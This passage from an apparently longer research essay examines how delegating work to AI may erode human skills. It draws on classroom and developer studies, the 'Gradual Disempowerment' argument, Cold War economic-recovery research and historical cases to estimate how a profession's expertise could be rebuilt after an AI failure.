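*When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes the largest classroom trial, which Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran with nearly 1,000 high-school students. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, and others with a tutor designed to make them work through the problems. The chatbot raised practice scores by 48 percent and the tutor by 127 percent, but in the exam the chatbot group did worse than students who had never used AI.

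*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three online experiments with 1,222 adults. The first may exaggerate the harm, because people who could not do fractions were more likely to stay in the AI group, where the AI solved the problems for them. The other two avoided this problem by testing everyone before the practice began.

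*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied 52 software developers, most with at least seven years of experience. The developers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with an unfamiliar programming library, then took a quiz on how it worked.

| What people practised | People in the analysis | Result without AI |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | Nearly 1,000 | Exam scores 17 percent lower after using the chatbot, no harm from the tutor |
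| Fractions | 585 | 71 percent correct after using AI, 77 percent without it |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76 percent correct after using AI, 89 percent without it |
| A new programming library | 52 | Quiz scores 17 percentage points lower after using AI |

The developers' result is the most directly relevant to delegation because the quiz covered reading code, finding errors and understanding the ideas behind the library, which are the skills a person needs to check what an AI has written. The AI also did not make the group significantly faster, partly because some people spent a long time writing questions to it.

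The fractions and reading results call for more caution. A session of about fifteen minutes is unlikely to make adults forget how to add fractions. Participants probably missed some useful practice, or made less effort once the AI was taken away. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers make unaided work feel slower and harder. Participants were also paid the same whether or not their answers were right, so they had little reason to keep trying. Someone whose job depended on the answer might try harder.

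### When AI teaches

How people use AI seems to matter more than whether they use it. In the fractions experiment, people who mostly asked for answers later got 65 percent right, compared with 76 percent for those who asked for hints. The group that asked for hints did about as well as people who had practised without AI. But people chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for hints may have been keener to learn.

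The same pattern appeared among Shen and Tamkin's developers. Those who handed the whole task to the AI took 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39 percent on the quiz. Those who had the AI write the code and then asked questions until they understood it took 24 minutes and scored 86 percent. The groups were very small, but they illustrate an employer's choice. Learning took less than five extra minutes, which a firm that pays only for finished code would have no reason to allow.

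Two smaller studies help explain the difference. In a logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people's later performance depended more on how much they had reasoned for themselves than on how often they had asked for help. A randomised trial in *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) did not find the weaker performance seen in earlier work. Its AI gave a full solution only on request, and fewer than 40 percent of the participants who had AI and no other intervention ever requested one.

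AI can also help beginners become better at their jobs. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach et al., 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI did better in their later colonoscopies than those who had trained conventionally, though the study covered only six doctors and did not assign them at random. Tsipursky describes a workplace study in which inexperienced employees seemed to keep what they had learned with AI's help. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* weighs the few findings of skill loss against a large body of research on earlier technologies that suggests the opposite.

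The trials that preserved learning used tools or habits that kept people thinking. They show that skill loss can be avoided, but not that firms would avoid it. Under full delegation, people would not learn even from a well-designed assistant, because they would not be doing the work at all.

### From individuals to whole sectors

A study that takes AI away from one person for an afternoon can't show what would happen if a whole profession lost it. The person in the study can still turn to textbooks, and to colleagues and teachers who know the work. If the whole profession had stopped practising, those colleagues would have forgotten it too.

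A workforce can also lose a skill even if no individual forgets it. Suppose a profession's members are spread evenly over forty-year careers, and it stops training newcomers. A quarter of its members would have retired after ten years and half after twenty. Tests of the remaining members would show no decline in skill. By the time the shortage became obvious, many of the best teachers would have left.

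Early signs of trouble have appeared at the start of careers. Stanford researchers estimated that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19 percent lower than it would otherwise have been, according to *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* (Faisal, 2026). Young technology workers also have a higher unemployment rate than technology workers in general. Slower hiring for other reasons could explain part of this, and a 19 percent fall still leaves most junior jobs in place. But the fall is more worrying in the long run than the colonoscopy results, because beginners who never get a first job cannot recover their skills by resuming practice.

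The danger to a country might also be smaller than individual losses suggest, because not everyone needs to keep a skill. If AI did 90 percent of structural engineering and the remaining engineers stayed in practice, they could check the AI's work and train others. The outcome depends on how many people keep practising, whether they cover all the essential specialities, and whether they can teach. None of the experiments measured these things, and Fan concludes that existing data cannot show whether AI is hindering people from developing skills across a population.

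### Why dependence might be hard to reverse

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and government without any AI seizing power. Each step would look sensible to whoever took it, but together the steps could be practically impossible to reverse.

Kulveit and colleagues begin their economic argument with competition. Training a human expert takes years, while a company can copy an AI for the cost of the computing power. Firms that insist on close human oversight would become slower and more expensive than their rivals, and might go out of business. Expectations would then speed up the change through what the paper calls "anticipatory disinvestment". If students and employers think AI will soon do a job, they stop paying to learn or teach it, and the resulting shortage of skilled people makes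 AI more necessary.

Suppose ten accounting firms each spend $1 million a year on training juniors. A firm that stops saves $1 million and can still hire accountants the others have trained. Every firm has the same incentive, and if all ten stop, there will eventually be no trained accountants to hire. All ten might prefer to keep training juniors, but a firm that does so alone will have higher costs than its rivals.

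Governments might not step in, because they too would need human skills less. Most states now depend on their citizens' taxes and labour, which gives them a reason to educate people and listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to one funded by oil, which has less need to listen to its citizens. Companies that profited from AI could also use their money to influence politics and public opinion.

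This argument is more useful for understanding how an economy could become dependent on AI, and why it might stay dependent while the AI worked, than for predicting what would happen if the AI failed. In that case, any firm that had kept its human accountants would have an advantage over its competitors, and wages for people with scarce skills would soar. Whether the economy could recover would depend on how quickly people could relearn those skills.

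Park, Kim and Han tried to answer this with a mathematical model. It describes how human skill, H, changes when people delegate a share D of their work:

change in H = α(H + 0.01)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

H measures skill on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (full). People learn only from the work they still do themselves, and forgetting increases as they delegate more. The numbers α and β set the speeds of learning and forgetting. Because learning depends on existing skill, it is about 25 times slower when H is 0 than when H is 0.5. Park and colleagues conclude that a society that had lost nearly all its skill could not recover within any practical period, even without AI.

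They put the recovery time at about 100/α, but their own equation gives a much shorter time. If delegation stops completely, skill rises from zero to one-half in about 4.6/α, and from one-quarter to one-half in about 1.1/α. Losing all skill would therefore cause a serious but temporary delay. Because learning speeds up as skill returns, recovery would take roughly four times as long as it would for a society that had kept a quarter of its skill.

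The model's other predictions are also doubtful. It implies that human skill collapses once AI reaches about 85 percent of expert ability. By Park and colleagues' own measure, AI reached that level in 2023, and no collapse has followed, though the model allows for a delay. They also base their rate of forgetting in medicine on the disputed Polish study. They assume that learning requires existing skill, which is plausible for a whole society but not for one person, since children who know no mathematics learn it from teachers who do.

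In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that Kulveit and colleagues consider only the pressures towards dependence, not those against it. Workers who lose their jobs or their independence can organise. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly to win rules on the use of AI. The people now at risk are often highly skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than the textile workers were.

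He also expects AI to spread at different speeds in different places. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger protection for workers than the United States, and the Chinese government tightly controls how companies use the technology. So the single "global and permanent" outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe seems unlikely to him.

Jedlička is right that people would resist, but resistance does not always succeed. He accepts that the machine-breakers had little lasting direct effect. He also describes how early choices can lock a society into a technology and people whose income depends on AI could form a powerful group to defend it. Both would make dependence harder to reverse.

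His point about uneven adoption matters more for recovery. If some countries kept their engineers, doctors and teachers in practice, they could help the others after a failure, as the United States helped Europe. But different laws would not guarantee this, because Europe could regulate AI more strictly than America and still let it do most of the same skilled work.

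## How could skills be rebuilt if no outside economy had kept them?

If every large economy had delegated its skilled work to AI and the AI then failed, each would have to rebuild from the people who still had those skills, while living on its stocks of food, medicines and spare parts. Even a small group of experts could eventually train a full workforce, because each new expert can teach others, but the stocks might run out first.

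### What the United States supplied

The table lists five kinds of help that Western Europe drew on after 1945 and what could replace each if no outside economy could provide it.

| American help | What it did for Europe | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Food, fuel and materials | Kept people and factories going during the recovery | Stocks, and whatever people could still produce by simpler methods |
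| Grants and credit | Let countries use more than they produced | None for the world as a whole |
| Working plants to visit | Let managers and workers watch better methods in use | Plants still under human control, simulators and films |
| Practised people | Taught, advised and answered questions | Remaining or retired experts, or AI systems that still worked |
| A proven standard to copy | Gave firms a target they knew was possible | Designs, records and products from before the failure |

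Nothing could replace outside credit, because a country can import more than it exports only if another country exports more than it imports. If all countries needed help at once, they could use more than they produced only by using up stocks. Governments could still move resources within their own borders, for example by taxing everyone to pay experts to teach.

Beginners probably couldn't pay for this teaching themselves. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models an economy in which people learn tacit knowledge only by working beside an expert. Beginners in the model can't borrow to pay for the best teachers, because a lender can't seize a skill if the borrower fails to repay. They give the expert their labour in exchange instead, and automation makes that labour less valuable to the expert.

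Examples of good work to copy would be the easiest thing to preserve. People would still have working bridges, medicines and software, and would know that humans had once made such things unaided. But these examples would help only people who could interpret them. The steelworkers at Tangshan had Soviet designs and still scrapped much of their steel.

### How long training would take

The following figures are an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose a country needs one million experts to run its essential services, and each expert can train two new ones a year. The number of experts then triples every year:

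experts after t years = starting number × 3^t

If the country starts with 100,000 experts, it reaches one million in about 2.1 years. If it starts with 1,000, it takes 6.3 years. If it starts with none, it never reaches one million, because nobody can teach the first class.

If stocks last three years, the country that starts with 100,000 experts succeeds with almost eleven months to spare. The one that starts with 1,000 has only 27,000 when its stocks run out, so it fails. To succeed, a country would need to start with about 37,000.

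The table shows what happens if training takes longer or if a tenth of the experts retire each year, assuming that colleagues take over the trainees of anyone who leaves.

| Time to train two people | Experts retiring each year | Years to one million from 100,000 | Years to one million from 1,000 | Experts needed at the start if stocks last three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | None | 2.1 | 6.3 | 37,000 |
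| 1 year | 10 percent | 2.2 | 6.5 | 41,000 |
| 2 years | None | 4.2 | 12.6 | 192,000 |
| 2 years | 10 percent | 4.5 | 13.4 | 212,000 |
| 4 years | None | 8.4 | 25.2 | 439,000 |
| 4 years | 10 percent | 9.4 | 28.3 | 481,000 |

Training time matters far more than retirement during the recovery, which adds little delay because new experts qualify much faster than old ones leave. If training takes two years instead of one, even the country with 100,000 experts runs out of stocks. Retirement before the failure is much more harmful. If a profession shrinks from 100,000 experts to 1,000 while AI does its work, the recovery takes about four years longer when training takes one year, and about seventeen years longer when training takes four.

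A government could shorten the training by teaching people one task at a time. A nurse might learn within weeks to calculate doses of a few common drugs, long before she could do everything a pharmacist does. That would keep some services running, but somebody would still have to handle the unusual cases.

The quality of the teachers also matters, because in Ide's model a beginner ends up exactly as skilled as the expert who taught her. If a country used all 100,000 of its experts as teachers, some beginners would learn from weak experts and end up equally weak. If it used only the best 10,000, it would need 4.2 years instead of 2.1, so a country short of time might have to accept less skilled teachers.

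### What RAND learned from planning for nuclear war

In the 1960s, economists at RAND, an American research institute that worked for the US Air Force, studied a similar race against dwindling stocks. In *Economic Viability After Thermonuclear War*, Winter (1963) asked whether the resources that survived a nuclear war could support the population. He estimated the most an economy could produce and did not predict what would happen.

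According to Hill (1987), in *Studies of Postdisaster Economic Recovery*, Winter called an economy viable if it could meet three needs without outside aid: its workers' consumption, fixed commitments such as defence, and the upkeep of its machines and stocks. In his model, the economy becomes viable once it has enough capital for

output = workers' needs + fixed commitments + upkeep

Suppose capital worth 100 survives a war and produces 50 units a year. Each year, workers need 60 units, fixed commitments take 10, and upkeep costs 5 percent of the capital. If new capital is as productive as the old, output covers these needs once capital reaches about 156. If food stocks can feed the workers for one year, the country can put 35 units of output into new capital, raising capital to 135. The food then runs out and the economy shrinks. If the stocks last two years, capital reaches 186 and the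 country can support itself.

Winter warned that this model was probably too optimistic, because it treats all workers and all machines as interchangeable. That warning applies even more strongly to a failure of AI, because a country can build machines with workers and materials from many industries, but it needs people who know a skill to teach it.

Another RAND economist, Paul Clark, estimated in 1958 how fast the United States could rebuild if an attack destroyed its 50 largest metropolitan areas, which had a third of the country's people and over half of its manufacturing capacity. Hill reports Clark's estimate that output would be 56 percent of its pre-attack level after one year. After ten years it would be 89 percent if the country kept its investment rate constant, or 128 percent if it held consumption down for the first five years. Clark assumed that output would grow in step with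 capital, so he took for granted that enough people would know how to run the new machines.

### Hirshleifer's historical survey

The Fraser Institute's *Can Economies Recover Quickly from Disaster?* (2023) describes Jack Hirshleifer's 1963 survey of past disasters for RAND, which included the firebombing of Hamburg in 1943. The raids destroyed about half the city's buildings but killed less than 3 percent of the people at risk. Electricity and gas supplies were adequate within days, and within a few months the city had regained 80 percent of its former productivity.

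Hamburg could rely on the rest of Germany, which took in around 500,000 of its people. In a later article for Econlib, Hirshleifer distinguished local disasters like Hamburg's from those that affect a whole society. Places hit by a local disaster almost always get outside help, whereas a society-wide disaster threatens the trade and specialisation that a modern economy depends on. If AI failed everywhere at once, every country would face a society-wide disaster.

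One of his society-wide cases was Russia after the revolution. The new Communist government seized farmers' crops, conscripted workers and tried to do without markets, and by 1920 industrial output was only 20 percent of its 1913 level. In 1921 the government allowed private trade again, and within two years industrial output was 75 percent above its 1920 level, though still only about 36 percent of its 1913 level.

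Hirshleifer noted that in some collapses "no obvious destruction of resources may be visible," according to an extract in *Quotation of the Day* (DBx, 2021). The same would be largely true of an economy that lost its AI. But the causes he identified were threats to property and the breakdown of money, which a government could repair fairly quickly by changing policy. Most Russian farmers and workers still knew their trades in 1921, but no change of policy could quickly replace surgeons or power engineers.

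Hirshleifer concluded in *Economic Recovery* (1965) that the historical record did not justify pessimism about recovery from nuclear war. His evidence is much less reassuring about AI, because it comes from Hamburg, Russia and post-war Germany, where people had kept most of their skills.

In *The Effects of Nuclear War*, the US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, expected the survivors of a large attack to lack some key industrial and technical skills, because the attack would kill more people in cities than in the countryside. If production did not recover before stocks ran out, people would have to consume less, which would probably reduce production further. The country might end up with something like a medieval economy. But the Office also said that a few million people could sustain a reasonably modern economy in favourable circumstances.

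### Retired workers

Retired experts could quickly return to work or teach. Hirshleifer counts them among the reserves that societies use after disasters, along with longer working hours and heavier use of machines.

Suppose 250,000 of a profession's one million members retired in the ten years before the failure. If a fifth of those retirees came back to teach, the country would have 50,000 teachers. Under the original assumptions, it would reach one million experts in 2.7 years, just before its three-year stocks ran out.

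But this reserve is temporary. If the profession had handed its work to AI twenty years before the failure, its recent retirees would have gone at least ten years without practising. Those who retired while still practising would mostly be in their eighties by the time of the failure.

### Written records

Records preserve designs, measurements and procedures, but usually leave out some of what experts know. The American factory reports of the 1950s, for instance, were of little use to anyone who did not already know the industry.

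The United States faced this problem with Fogbank, a secret material used in nuclear warheads. It closed the plant that made Fogbank, then needed more to refurbish its warheads. *The Fog of War*, in the Washington Examiner, quotes congressional auditors who found that the government's nuclear weapons agency had kept few records from the 1980s and that nearly all the expert staff had retired or left.

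The agency eventually made Fogbank again and said the new material was at least as good as the old. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the agency admitted that retirements had made the work harder but denied that it had lost the knowledge. The auditors put the cost overruns at $69 million. In a separate article, the Center argues that the auditors blamed poor management and did not show a lack of expertise.

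Either way, people can re-create a difficult process after most of the original staff have gone. But the agency drew on experts from other nuclear facilities and private companies. If the whole economy had delegated such work to AI, those experts might be missing too.

Miton and DeDeo (2022), in *The Cultural Transmission of Tacit Knowledge*, explain why a teacher can pass on more than anyone could write down. They treat a skill as a set of habits that have to fit together, such as how a rider holds her hands and back. The teacher corrects a few habits, and the learner discovers the others by noticing what feels or works better. In a simulation of a skill with 30 habits, the teacher corrected only four, and about 70 percent of learners got all 30 right.

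The other learners often developed very different habits, and further teaching might not have helped them. In the earlier illustration, if only 70 percent of trainees succeeded, a country starting with 100,000 experts would need 2.6 years to reach one million, and one starting with 1,000 would need 7.9 years.

A country without steelmakers could probably learn to make steel again by trial and error, but it might waste years and a lot of iron. Miton and DeDeo conclude that tacit knowledge is essentially impossible to recover once lost, which is true of the exact practice in their model. A society usually needs only a method that works, though, and their model allows some learners to find different methods that are about as good.

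### Keeping people in practice

The surest way to have experts after an AI failure is to keep some people working without AI beforehand. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), a paper on how companies should prepare to lose an AI service, argues that a manual backup is real only if its staff still know the work and practise it often enough. If a company has let its old process lapse, the paper calls the backup "fictional", even if it is listed in the emergency plan.

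Regular tests could show whether staff can still do the work without AI. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (2025) recommends giving less experienced workers occasional tasks without it. If their work with AI improves while their unaided work gets worse, the organisation is losing its ability to cope when the AI fails. A bank could, for example, have its staff assess a hundred loan applications by hand each month and compare the results with those of earlier years.

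Park and colleagues used their model to estimate how much practice people would need. With AI at 90 percent of expert ability, average human skill fell to 0.159 on a scale from 0 to 1. Requiring people to do 20 percent of tasks without AI raised it to 0.305, and 40 percent raised it to 0.528. At 20 percent, people would still have lost about two-thirds of their ability, though Park and colleagues describe the result as preserving 92 percent more skill. The model's assumptions are doubtful, so the exact figures deserve little confidence.

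Having some people practise full-time would probably be better than having everyone practise one day a week. Suppose a profession of one million keeps 200,000 people in full practice. They could train the rest in about a year and a half under the original assumptions. If all one million had kept only a third of their skill, average skill would be higher, but perhaps nobody could safely perform an operation or restart a power station. The full-time group would have to cover every essential speciality and include some people young enough to replace those who retired.

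Park and colleagues also find that AI failures can help people keep their skills. In their model, average skill was 0.346 when AI was unavailable a quarter of the time and 0.127 when it never failed. Planned outages could give people the same practice with less danger. The US aviation regulator already recommends that airline pilots fly manually more often during quiet parts of a flight. Rehearsals might also improve coordination, since Hill cites a study of six natural disasters in which earlier experience helped local officials manage recovery.

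People would also need equipment they could operate without AI. In the 1970s, researchers studying recovery from nuclear war worried that factories were replacing air-powered controls with electronic ones, which an attack could disable more easily and which relied on parts from a few places. A factory built for AI to run could pose a similar problem if it had no manual controls.

All this practice costs money and produces nothing extra as long as the AI keeps working. Competing firms would be tempted to cut it, so governments would probably have to require it or pay for it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that keeping human expertise, independent backup systems and tested procedures for switching over makes interrupting an AI less disruptive. These preparations would also make it easier to turn off an AI that people no longer trusted.

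### AI systems as teachers

If one company's AI failed but others still worked, the others might be the best teachers available. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes using AI to create simulated practice where apprenticeships have collapsed. A trainee electrician could diagnose hundreds of simulated faults before touching a live circuit.

AI could remove the shortage of teachers. If it could help train 400,000 people a year, a country would reach one million experts in two and a half years, even if it started with none. Access to real patients, machines and building sites might then become the main limit. The school trial described earlier suggests that a well-designed AI tutor need not harm learning, but it falls far short of showing that AI alone can turn beginners into surgeons.

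AI teachers would be of little use if they had the same fault as the system that failed. *Expert Assessment* (2025), which examines AI's environmental risks, warns that entire sectors might depend on the same or very similar models from a few companies. Switching providers would help if one company's data centres lost power, but not if every provider's model had the same fault.

They would also fail if people no longer trusted any AI. A country that had turned off its medical AI because of hidden errors could hardly let a similar system train its doctors without checking the lessons. Some skills are easier to check than others. A welder can test a joint by breaking it, but a flaw in a bridge's design may not appear for decades.

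A few human experts would make AI teachers much more useful. A thousand doctors could not quickly train a million people, but they might be able to check the lessons and test a sample of the students. Countries could also keep older AI systems offline as backups, if people had tested them and they did not share the newer systems' faults.

### Would some country always keep the skills?

If countries adopt AI at different speeds, as Jedlička expects, those that still had practised people could become the new external reservoir.

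Even a small group of outsiders can help restore lost skills. *Introducing the North Water* describes the Inughuit, a people of north-west Greenland isolated between the seventeenth and nineteenth centuries. When Europeans met them in the 1810s, the Inughuit no longer had kayaks, bows or fishing spears. In the 1860s, when there were only about a hundred Inughuit, about 16 people arrived from Baffin Island in Canada and taught them to make and use all three. The newcomers adopted the Inughuit sledge, which they thought better than their own.

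Forgetting was probably only part of the reason the Inughuit lost kayaks. *Life around the North Water ecosystem* links the loss to a shrinking population and notes that kayaks required wood. European ships later provided a new source of wood, so the recovery may have depended on materials as well as teaching. The Inughuit also had about one teacher for every six people, far more teachers per person than any modern country could expect.

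A small outside source could help much more with skills than with goods. American aid cost the United States a little over 1 percent of its output and was worth about 2 percent of the recipients' output, because the American economy was nearly twice as large as all of theirs together. If the economies of the countries that had kept their skills were together only a tenth as large as those of the countries needing help, giving the same share of output would supply goods worth about 0.1 percent of the recipients' output.

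Teaching can spread further because students become teachers. If outsiders sent 1,000 experts to a country that had none, it could still have one million experts in 6.3 years under the original assumptions. But that would be too late if its food stocks lasted only three years, so the country would also need larger stocks or food from abroad.

The surviving skills would also have to match what was missing. Late adopters might be poorer countries whose engineers knew older equipment. Those engineers could be very helpful in restoring clinics, farms and basic electricity supplies, but less helpful in restarting an advanced chip factory. If only a few countries had ever made a particular machine and all of them had delegated the work, late adoption elsewhere would not help.

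Even countries that had the skills might not share them. The United States had spare food and a strong political motive to help Western Europe, but the Soviet Union withdrew its experts from China after a quarrel. Hill calls the international economy the most overlooked topic in research on recovery from nuclear war, and warns that foreign governments might be reluctant to trade. After an AI failure, foreign countries might also need their experts at home, particularly if they had relied on imports from the countries in trouble.

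Governments could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance who would help whom. One country might keep a large group of power engineers in practice while another did the same for makers of essential medicines, and each would promise to send teachers to the other. But every government would be tempted to save money by relying on the others, and a country hit by the same failure might be unable to keep its promise.
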